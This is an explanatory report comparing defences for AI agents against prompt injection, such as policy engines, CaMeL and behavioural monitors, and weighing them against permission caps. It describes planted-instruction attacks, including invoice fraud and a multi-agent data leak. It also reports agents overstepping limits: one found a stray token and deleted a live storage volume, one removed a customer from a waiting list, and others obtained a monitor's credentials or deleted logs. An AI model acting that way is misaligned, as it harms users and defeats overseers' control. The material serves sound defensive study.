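A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. Progent adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

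*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

To check whether a policy change expands the agent's permissions, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. If no such call exists, the change counts as narrowing the policy. Otherwise it counts as expanding it and needs approval, even if the new policy is stricter in every other way.

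On Monday, the agent finds the purchase order, and the model proposes allowing only a payment of $6,200 to the packaging supplier's account. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once. On Tuesday, the hidden text may cause the model to propose adding the attacker's account. If it does, the solver finds that the change would allow a payment the old policy blocked, and Progent asks a person for approval. The fraud then succeeds only if that person approves the change.

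Narrowing is a drawback if the agent handles several invoices in one session, because after Monday's change it can't pay a second supplier without a new approval. The company could avoid this by starting a separate session for each invoice.

A company can also write fixed policies that apply to every task. Progent checks the fixed policy first and moves on to the task's policy only if the fixed one neither allows nor forbids the call. A fixed policy of "allow payments up to $10,000" would therefore let Tuesday's $9,400 payment through without a check against the task's policy. "Forbid payments above $10,000" avoids this, because Progent would still check smaller payments against the task's policy.

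### Conseca

Progent's policy model reads untrusted text when it proposes changes. Conseca, the design in *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), avoids this. Its policy model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and "trusted context", meaning information the developer has judged an attacker is unlikely to control. It writes one policy for the whole task and explains each limit in plain language. The agent may still read an attacker's email and try to obey it, but the email can't change the policy.

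In one example, a user named Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The trusted context includes the email addresses on the system but not the contents of any message. The resulting policy forbids deleting anything and lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The subject-line rule shows how a policy can be too narrow, since it would block an urgent reply headed "Server down".

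For the accounts-payable agent, the trusted context could include the open purchase orders and the bank accounts on file. The policy would then allow payments only to those accounts, and Tuesday's payment would fail. A payment to an honest supplier that had changed banks would also fail until an employee updated the record. If suppliers could edit their own records online, the company shouldn't treat the account list as trusted.

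Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge two basic limits. The policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. The model also can't predict actions that depend on text it isn't allowed to read. For example, if a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, Conseca has to write the policy without access to the email's text.

### CaMeL

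With Progent and Conseca, the model that chooses the agent's actions still reads the attacker's email. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gives these two jobs to separate models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains, a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete Python program for the task. A second, quarantined model extracts information from outside text but has no access to the agent's tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

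For an invoice, the planning model might write:

```
email   = read_invoice_email()
invoice = quarantined_model("Get supplier, amount, account", email)
order   = find_order(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)
if order.found:
    pay_invoice(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The hidden text in Tuesday's email can't make the agent skip the purchase-order lookup, because the planning model wrote that step without seeing the email. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a new one.

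The email can still supply a false account number. If the attacker had copied the details of a genuine open order, this program would find the order and pay the attacker. CaMeL therefore also lets a company set policies on the values that reach each tool. For example, a policy could block any payment whose account number came from an email. The interpreter has recorded the source of `invoice.account`, so it would block this call.

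It would also block Monday's payment, so the planning model would have to write a program that gets the account number from the supplier records instead. The email would still determine which supplier's record the program opens, so the account number would depend partly on the email. The company's policy has to allow the program to use the supplier's name from the email this way, but refuse account numbers taken from the email.

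The protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL without any policies on values, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to also send the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled this text as data, but the coordinator's program inserted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model received the planted instruction as part of its user's request, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to the outside address.

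The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data to the next agent separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the next planning model never receives the database's contents.

### Attack success and completed tasks

Researchers have tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, and CaMeL on versions of it. Conseca has had only a small test of its own. The last row of the table comes from *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), which adapted CaMeL to compare it with its own design.

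| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | about the same with and without it |
| Conseca | 20 office tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | no rate measured | 14.0 without it, 12.0 with it |
| CaMeL | multi-agent AgentDojo, five models | 12.9% without it, 0.2% with it | with GPT-5.5, 86.6% without it and 73.2% with it |
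| CaMeL, adapted by Ma and Schmid | AgentDojo | none of 629 | 29 of 97 |

The 1.0% attack success rate in Progent (Shi et al.) depended on how well GPT-4o wrote the policies, not on the approval rule, because the test automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The first policy alone reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded in a separate test with human review, but Progent assumed that the reviewer would notice a malicious address. Anthropic's coding study suggests that many real reviewers wouldn't, since its testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

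The Progent tests also left out two attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because the design isn't meant to stop them. Attacks written to fool the policy model raised the attack success rate only slightly. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which proposes a competing control, reran Progent and observed no successful attacks. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of those involving email, calendars and files.

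Conseca's test included one planted email, which asked for all messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded to a certain employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. One planted email is very little evidence about attacks in general, but the test is more informative about usefulness. The agent completed about as many tasks with Conseca as with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion (12.2), and it completed none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes.

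The CaMeL results in the third row come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who divided each AgentDojo workspace among several agents. They set no policies on values, so the results show only the effect of fixing the plan in advance. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL passed from one agent's data into another's instructions, and multi-CaMeL stopped all of these attacks.

Results for individual models varied widely around the 12.9% average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may simply be too weak for newer models. For a company using GPT-5.5, the test can therefore measure how many more tasks the agent fails to complete with CaMeL, but not how much protection CaMeL adds.

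The drop in task completion varies widely. On AssetOpsBench, a second benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Completion falls partly because the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

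Planning in advance also becomes harder as tasks get less predictable. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a CaMeL plan for an AgentDojo task averages 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. In one version for agents that operate a computer, the averages are 41.1 and 39.7, because the plan has to cover many possible states of the computer.

### Informing a decision and granting authority

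All three designs need a rule for which sources may influence which decisions. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between settling a choice within the rights a user has granted and expanding those rights. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to the company's contact at a partner organisation. A trusted directory lists Alice as that contact, which settles a choice the user left open. The agent then retrieves a document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The document may contain useful facts for the report, but it has no authority to add a recipient.

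Similarly, the agent may take the packaging supplier's approved account from the supplier records, but it may not add a payee based on an email. Even an honest supplier that knows its own bank details has no authority to change where the company sends money.

Limiting the form of a source's answer doesn't solve this problem. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer leaves no room for hidden instructions, but an unauthorised "yes" could still release confidential data. The software needs to check that the person or system answering is authorised to approve the release.

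A user can also authorise a source in advance, for example by letting a manager's task list direct the agent, but only within a fixed set of actions. This would partly overcome Conseca's second limit, because the policy could name those actions before anyone knew what was on the list.

### Restrictions lost in translation

Some of a correct policy's restrictions may be lost when it is translated into credentials and rules. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues the agent a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service checks this credential correctly and would deliver anything the agent sent to anyone.

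Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls allow, *α* translates these effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. The system preserves the policy's restrictions only if

*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

In other words, everything that the credentials and checks allow must lie within the approved policy. In the mail example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains one delivery to Alice, but the credential also allows a delivery to Bob. The condition therefore fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because it concerns what the controls allow. This is why a test in which the agent behaves well can't show that the restrictions have survived. If the controls blocked every delivery, including the one to Alice, the condition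 would hold, but the user's job wouldn't get done.

One remedy is to tie an approval to the exact request, as SecureClaw does. Ma and Schmid illustrate it with an agent that forwards an invoice for approval. A gateway records the recipient, channel, invoice version, caller and session in a fixed format, then uses a secret key to compute a code from them. The policy engine's approval covers only that code. A separate program, which alone can send the email, recomputes the code just before sending. If a hijacked agent has changed the recipient, the codes differ and the program refuses to send it. The program also refuses approvals that are out of date or already used.

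On AgentDojo, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Tying an approval to the exact request ensures only that the agent does what somebody approved, and Ma and Schmid note that an approved action can still be wrong if the policy is too coarse.

Tools can also change. A tool might start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and arguments, so the old rule would still match and would allow the new disclosure. Zhou and Zhang suggest describing everything each tool may read, send or change. Whenever a tool is updated, a company could compare the old and new descriptions and check whether the existing policy covers the new behaviour.

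### One purchase and two agents

Restrictions can also get lost when an agent divides its work. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The user's agent passes the job to two purchasing agents and gives each permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items.

The remedy is a shared record that starts with one permitted purchase. Agent A must reserve the item in this record before buying it. The reservation reduces the number of purchases remaining to zero, so agent B's request fails. Checking the number and reserving the item must happen in one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could read "one remaining" before either changed it, and both would buy the item.

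Suppose agent A then sends its order but receives no reply. The shop may or may not have processed it. If A tries again with the same order identifier, a shop that detects duplicates can avoid selling the item twice. But an AI agent may instead change its plan, for example by ordering from another shop, which won't recognise the identifier. Withdrawing A's permission would stop a second attempt but wouldn't cancel the first. The record should therefore keep the item reserved until the first shop reports what happened.

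The accounts-payable agent could make the same mistake if two of its helpers each received permission to pay the $6,200 invoice. If each helper had to reserve the invoice number first, only one could pay.

### What a monitor may change

A behavioural monitor can work alongside these checks if it can reduce an agent's rights but not expand them. After a suspicious email, for instance, it might lower the payment limit for that session, pause the agent, or send the next payment to an employee for confirmation.

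Progent's rule for policy changes would serve this purpose, although Progent doesn't propose it for monitors. A monitor's change would take effect immediately if *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that the new policy allows no action the old one forbids. Any other change would need approval from someone authorised to give it.

This arrangement would make false alarms less disruptive. If each alert limited the session to accounts the company had paid before, harmless sessions that needed only those accounts would finish normally.

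Somebody also has to decide how an agent gets its rights back. Under Progent's rule, restoring a right counts as an expansion, so it needs approval. In their survey of agent security, Shi and colleagues propose a ratio of trust to destructiveness, which could restore independence automatically. If an email from an unknown sender reduced trust in the agent's information from 0.9 to 0.3, the ratio would fall to a third, and a payment that had been automatic might need confirmation. Payments would become automatic again once trust recovered, but an attacker who could raise the ratio could also remove the need for confirmation.

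### Wrong policies and tired approvers

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people also make mistakes when writing them by hand. On the Agent Security Bench, a benchmark with harmful tools that resemble useful ones, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy model had allowed a harmful tool whose name and description seemed to fit the task. Handwritten rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust stopped them all.

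Task-based policies are also a poor defence against the user. Progent, Conseca and CaMeL all treat the user's request as trustworthy. If a clerk asks the agent to split the $18,000 invoice, a policy based on that request may allow it, so the company needs a rule that the clerk can't change.

People tire of approval requests if they receive too many. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes were expansions. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect policies written for each task to tire people less than general ones, but they haven't measured this. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping calls that carry out a single decision. Approving Monday's payment could then also cover the email that confirms it to the supplier.

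An agent can avoid some requests for more permissions by choosing a different plan. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent could prepare a report from approved records on the company's own computers, or collect a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, so a tool that only trims unused permissions would remove nothing. Zhou and Zhang want the agent to look first for a plan that does the job well enough with its existing permissions, and to ask for more only if it finds none.

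## The argument for replacement, premise by premise

The combined designs keep an agent's permissions and also check its task. Someone who favours full replacement would call those permissions unnecessary. The argument has five premises:

1. A permission check can't separate good uses of valid authority from bad ones.
2. A monitor that assesses behaviour or intent can.
3. A monitor that judges every action therefore makes a list of permissions redundant.
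4. Fixed permissions are also harmful, because they are either too loose for an agent or too obstructive.
5. Nothing else that a company needs depends on them.

If all five premises were true, removing permissions would be sensible, but a writer who defends all five is hard to find. The strongest version of the argument combines claims from several articles, mostly by people who sell security products or advice and who don't reach its conclusion themselves.

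### Good and bad uses of the same permissions

Zenity's *Beyond Authorization*, an article from a company that sells intent detection, describes an agent that can read customer records and send email. An analyst might use it to summarise sales, or an attacker might use it to steal the records. The agent might also email a contract to the wrong person by mistake. Its permissions are the same in all three cases.

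Security Today's *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance* gives the example of a healthcare agent that summarises patient information for clinicians. The agent opens medical histories, laboratory results, imaging data and billing records. The access-control system permits each step, although the systems holding these records normally fall under separate compliance rules.

The premise is correct about any particular set of permissions, because a check given the same facts always makes the same decision. It is weaker about permissions in general, because a company can often have the check consider another fact. If the sales agent could email customer records only to addresses inside the company, the attacker couldn't send them to an outside account. Security Today itself recommends writing down an agent's purpose before deployment and granting only the privileges that purpose requires,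 which might have kept the healthcare agent out of the billing records.

An example in TechRadar is harder to prevent with permissions. A retailer's assistant has no access to personal details. When a user asks it to find the customers most likely to cancel a subscription, it combines activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories, and produces a list of specific people. Restrictions on individual sources wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to read all of them. A rule against combining them would, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the analysis.

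### Whether a monitor can separate them

TechRadar's article, by the co-founder of a firm that sells security for agents, claims that adaptive models can "distinguish legitimate reasoning from suspicious inference". The retail example is a difficult test of that claim because the user asked for customers who might cancel, and the list matches the request. A monitor could flag the list only if somebody had given it a policy against identifying individuals.

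The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a real case of the same difficulty in a notice of August 11. An AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, though it helped achieve what they wanted. A monitor that checked only whether an action served the request might have allowed the removal, but a booking system that let each customer's account change only that customer's entries would have blocked it.

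Zenity acknowledges that the available methods have limits. A company could map every legitimate path an agent may take and raise an alert when the agent deviates, but the number of paths grows too quickly when many agents use many tools. Testing actions first in an isolated copy of the system is usually too slow and expensive for continuous use. Learning an agent's normal pattern of tool calls looks more promising, but nobody has found an easy way to do this for every agent in a large company without giving analysts too many false alarms.

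The article favours small models trained on real attacks. It says they outperform large general models on real traffic, but it gives no error rates. It also recommends using two detectors. One catches as many attacks as possible and passes its alerts to a language model for filtering, and the other raises few false alarms and blocks actions immediately. This division is reasonable, but the blocking detector will tend to miss more attacks than the other, and its recall is what matters for an irreversible payment.

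Some behaviour is much easier to judge. Valenzuela, whose team works at the security vendor Arctic Wolf, recommends honey tokens, which are bait that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake password. An agent that touches one has almost certainly gone beyond its job. But the accounts-payable agent could pay Tuesday's fraudulent invoice without touching one. An attacker who uses a trusted agent's stolen identity can also stay close to that agent's usual behaviour. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that detection tuned to normal behaviour may then find nothing until an anomaly appears.

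Ernstberger would have a monitor judge only whether the next action is safe to allow, using three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with usual behaviour | new destinations, unusual volumes of data | a new agent has no history |
| Tracing the influence of untrusted text | an email that leads to a payment or a password request | some harmful sessions involve no such text |
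| The sequence of actions | a series of steps that looks dangerous only as a whole | coarse descriptions lose detail, and fine ones produce noise |

Monitors can therefore distinguish some cases that a permission check can't. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the better ones caught about nine in ten successful hijacks. Whether a company could rely on such a monitor alone depends on how much damage the hijacks it misses can do.

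### Whether a monitor makes permissions redundant

TechRadar's headline that agents will make access control "obsolete" comes closest to an outright claim of redundancy, although the article itself doesn't argue this. The reasoning would be sound if the monitor were perfect, because it would block every harmful action and permissions would only add refusals of harmless ones. If the monitor is imperfect, permissions also limit the damage from attacks it misses.

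Suppose a hijack that nobody stops costs *D* when the agent has broad rights and *d* when it has narrow ones. Let *r* be the monitor's recall. A company that relies only on the monitor loses *D* in each hijack that the monitor misses, so its expected loss per hijack is (1 − *r*)*D*. A company that relies only on a cap, meaning narrow permissions without a monitor, loses *d* every time. The monitor alone is better only if

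(1 − *r*)*D* < *d*,

which is the same as

*r* > 1 − *d*/*D*.

If *D* is $1,000,000 and *d* is $10,000, the monitor must catch more than 99% of hijacks to beat the cap. Now suppose there are ten hijacks and the monitor catches 90% of them. The expected losses are:

- monitor alone: 10 × 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $1,000,000
- cap alone: 10 × $10,000 = $100,000
- both: 10 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $10,000

All these amounts are invented for illustration. The calculation assumes that the monitor blocks every hijack it detects before any money leaves, and that false alarms cost nothing. It also assumes that each miss is independent of the others and of whether the agent's rights are broad or narrow, and that the cap always holds. Different assumptions can change the result considerably.

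#### Independent misses

The average loss is $1,000,000, but the actual loss can vary widely. If misses are independent, the monitor has a 35% chance of catching all ten hijacks, in which case the company loses nothing. It also has a 26% chance of missing at least two, costing the company $2,000,000 or more. A company could therefore rely on a monitor for a long time, suffer no loss, and wrongly conclude that it doesn't need permissions.

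Misses may not be independent in practice. An attacker who finds a message that gets past the monitor can send it again. In the extreme case, the monitor either catches all ten hijacks or misses all ten. The average loss is still $1,000,000, but the company now faces a 10% chance of losing $10,000,000. The cap alone costs $100,000 in either case.

#### Caps that leak

The cap may also protect less than it seems to. If the agent can make 20 payments of $10,000 before anyone notices, *d* is $200,000, and the monitor needs to catch only 80% of hijacks to beat the cap.

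An agent might get round the cap altogether. NIST warns that even an agent with tightly limited rights may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more. Let *q* be the chance that a hijacked agent does this and causes the full loss *D*. The expected loss with the cap alone becomes (1 − *q*)*d* + *qD*, and the monitor alone is better if

*r* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*/*D*).

If *q* is 5%, a hijack costs an average of $59,500 with the cap alone, instead of $10,000, and the recall the monitor needs falls from 99% to about 94%. A company comparing permissions with a monitor therefore shouldn't take the permissions on trust either, and should test how often an agent can escape them.

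#### Rights that nobody can narrow

Some agents need dangerous rights to do their jobs at all. An agent that pays a construction firm's contractors may have to send $900,000 at a time. As *d* approaches *D*, the cap prevents less and less of the loss, and even a poor monitor does better:

| Loss per hijack with narrow rights (*d*) | Recall the monitor needs to beat the cap | Ten hijacks, cap alone | Ten hijacks, monitor alone | Ten hijacks, both |
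|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 99% | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| $200,000 | 80% | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| $900,000 | 10% | $9,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

*D* is still $1,000,000 in every row, and the monitor still catches 90%. In the last row, the monitor accounts for nearly all of the reduction in expected loss, and the cap reduces it by only another $100,000. Using both controls still gives the smallest loss in every row, so the cap isn't redundant even in the last one, which is the best case for advocates of monitoring.

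#### The cost of false alarms

Ignoring false alarms favours the monitor, because it could reach 99% recall by flagging almost everything. Nearly every payment would then have to wait for an employee.

False alarms can also make a monitor a poor addition to a cap. With a cap of $10,000, a monitor with 90% recall saves an average of $9,000 per hijack, or $9 per session if one session in 1,000 is hijacked. If the monitor also flags 5% of harmless sessions, and each false alarm takes $20 of staff time, the false alarms cost about $1 per session. The monitor is worth having at that attack rate, but it would not be if fewer than about one session in 9,000 were hijacked.

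### Whether fixed permissions suit agents

Aegis Labs, which promotes its own access-control specification, told NIST that existing controls "over-scope or under-scope agents". Banerjee, a consultant on identity and AI security, has seen a company use one agent identity for eight workflows with very different risks, all under the same standing permissions. Permissions broad enough for the riskiest workflow are too broad for the other seven. If the company narrowed them to suit the safest, the agent couldn't do the rest.

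An incident that Ernstberger describes illustrates both problems. An agent was working on a test version of a system when a credential failed. Instead of asking for help, it searched for another and found a token for Railway, a cloud-hosting service. That token also gave access to the live system, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume there. The intended credential was too restrictive for the agent to continue, and the token it found was far too powerful.

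The incident is an argument against leaving powerful, long-lived credentials where an agent can find them. It doesn't show that the agent should have had fewer restrictions. If the token had covered only the test system, the deletion would have failed, whatever the agent was trying to do.

The premise is therefore mostly right about fixed permissions, but permissions don't have to be fixed. In the case Banerjee describes, the company could give each workflow its own identity and issue certificates that expire within minutes. Banerjee says that when such systems have gone wrong, the damage stayed within one task. He gives no figures, but one would expect this if the agent holds no other rights. NIST's post also describes Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets an agent request permission for one specific action instead of a broad category. For example, the accounts-payable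 agent could request permission to pay $6,200 to one supplier.

Narrow rights can still block legitimate work. Noyan's classifier removed a necessary permission in about one test task in five, and a person who has to approve every exception will eventually stop reading the requests. A company can weigh these problems against the losses that narrow rights prevent. In the invented example, a company whose monitor already has 90% recall can narrow rights to reduce the possible loss from $1,000,000 to $10,000. Because the monitor misses one hijack in ten, this saves an average of 0.1 × $990,000 = $99,000 per hijack.

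Suppose one session in ten needs a manager's approval and each approval costs $20, for an average of $2 per session. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, the narrower rights save an average of $99 per session, far more than the approvals cost. If fewer than about one in 49,500 is hijacked, the approvals cost more on average than the narrower rights save. A company might still want the narrower rights, because a single loss of $1,000,000 could be ruinous while the cost of approvals is predictable.

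### What else depends on identity and permissions

An advocate of removal also has to assume that a company uses permissions for nothing else. None of these writers defends it, and several reject it. The last section of Zenity's article is headed "The Authorization Era Is Ending", but in it Zenity says that agents still need identities, entitlements and audit trails.

A monitor has to identify which agent is acting, because the same action can suit one agent's purpose and violate another's. It may also have to identify the user. For example, Zenity suggests a rule about intent under which a user from research and development should never cause an agent to seek data on employees' pay. To enforce it, the monitor has to detect what the agent is seeking and get the user's department from the identity system.

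A monitor also needs identities to stop the right agent. If eight agents share one API key and one is hijacked, revoking the key stops all eight. With separate credentials, the company can disable only the hijacked agent. Ending that agent's program may not be enough, because an attacker who has copied its credential can keep using it from another computer.

Investigators need identities too. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions want records that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes how weak records can mislead. In its example, an attacker compromises a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's excessive rights. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs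 look legitimate because they show a trusted agent doing its work.

These are all reasons to keep identities, but a company could keep every agent's identity and still delete its list of permissions. Some protections depend on the permissions themselves, such as separation of duties, which Ernstberger lists among the basic reasons for access control. For example, the person who requests a payment should not also be able to approve it. A monitor could block any payment with the same requester and approver, but that would be a permission rule enforced by a different program.

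The monitor also needs protection. In another example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a company gives an agent that installs software updates broad rights to change files. A malicious employee asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, so any monitor that relied on them loses its evidence. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitor.

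If nothing except the monitor protected its rules and logs, an agent could disable it after a single missed attack. The monitor would then detect nothing else the agent did, however high its recall had been in tests. A permission that keeps the agent out of the monitor's files works even when the monitor misses an attack. This is a serious problem for removing access control entirely, because the monitor's reliability partly depends on the permissions it is supposed to replace.

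### Official guidance in 2026

In NIST's concept paper of February 2026, Booth and colleagues start from identity, asking how organisations can apply existing standards for identification, authentication and authorisation to agents. They also ask how an agent might convey the intent of an action, how it could record that intent in tamper-proof logs, and whether its permissions could change with its circumstances. They are considering these measures as additions to authorisation.

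The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for November. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has made a summary of the comments available and will review further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In a post on agents and identity that draws on the same comments, NIST concludes that current identity standards are the foundation for future agent systems.

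A separate NIST consultation covered agent security more broadly. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that basic security principles remain relevant but need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others asked for verifiable agent identities, limited authorisation and very fast revocation. Okta sells identity software, so both sides of this debate have commercial interests.

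The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a non-profit security organisation's list of threats, covers attacks such as goal hijacking and tool misuse. Valenzuela counts eight of the ten as fundamentally failures of identity and authorisation. His count supports identity controls less than it seems to, because his main example is prompt injection, in which, as he says, every identity check can pass. The failure is in authorising the particular action. He proposes checking each action against a scope the company defined before deployment, and also monitoring the agent's behaviour.

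The most direct official advice is the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, which rules out removing access controls. They also criticise permission checks that run only when an agent starts, because an attacker may later exploit an old approval. They recommend a central policy check on each action, several overlapping controls, and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

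The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the centre's parent agency, summarises the guidance as calling for strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight. In July, the Directorate (2026) added that oversight may include live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt an agent. This guidance is based on expert judgement, not on experiments comparing monitoring alone with permissions alone, but none of these agencies recommends replacing one with the other.

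### Removal, demotion and addition

**Removal** is a bad idea for agents that can do serious damage. In the main example, a monitor would need a recall above 99% to match a $10,000 cap, but the better monitors in published tests reach about 90%. Removal might be tolerable for an agent that works on a disposable copy of some data, since it could do little harm there even with broad rights. But keeping the agent away from the original data is itself an access restriction.

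**Demotion** can be reasonable if the company loosens permissions only as far as the monitor's recall justifies. Suppose the company raises its cap from *d* to *d*′ when it introduces the monitor. Its expected loss per hijack doesn't increase if

(1 − *r*)*d*′ ≤ *d*, or *d*′ ≤ *d* / (1 − *r*).

If the monitor had a recall of 90%, the accounts-payable agent's limit could rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Ten hijacks would cost an expected $100,000, the same as under the old limit with no monitor, and far fewer invoices would need a manager's approval. With a recall of 80%, the limit could rise only to $50,000.

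But the monitor's recall may be lower than the company thinks. If attackers learned to evade the monitor and its recall fell to 50%, ten hijacks would cost an expected $500,000 with the higher limit and $50,000 with the old one. Before raising the limit, the company should measure recall on its own agents, against attackers who try to evade the monitor. This fits the Australian Cyber Security Centre's recommendation to expand agents' access in stages and reverse the expansion after failures.

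**Addition** is the safest choice, because a monitor that can only block actions can't enable a hijacked agent to do more. Its main drawbacks are delay, running costs and false alarms, which may outweigh the benefit if attacks are very rare and permissions are already tight. Adding a monitor also doesn't correct permissions that are too broad. If the accounts-payable agent could already pay out $1,000,000, ten hijacks would still cost an expected $1,000,000 with a monitor that caught 90% of them. The company would lose less with the $10,000 cap and no monitor.
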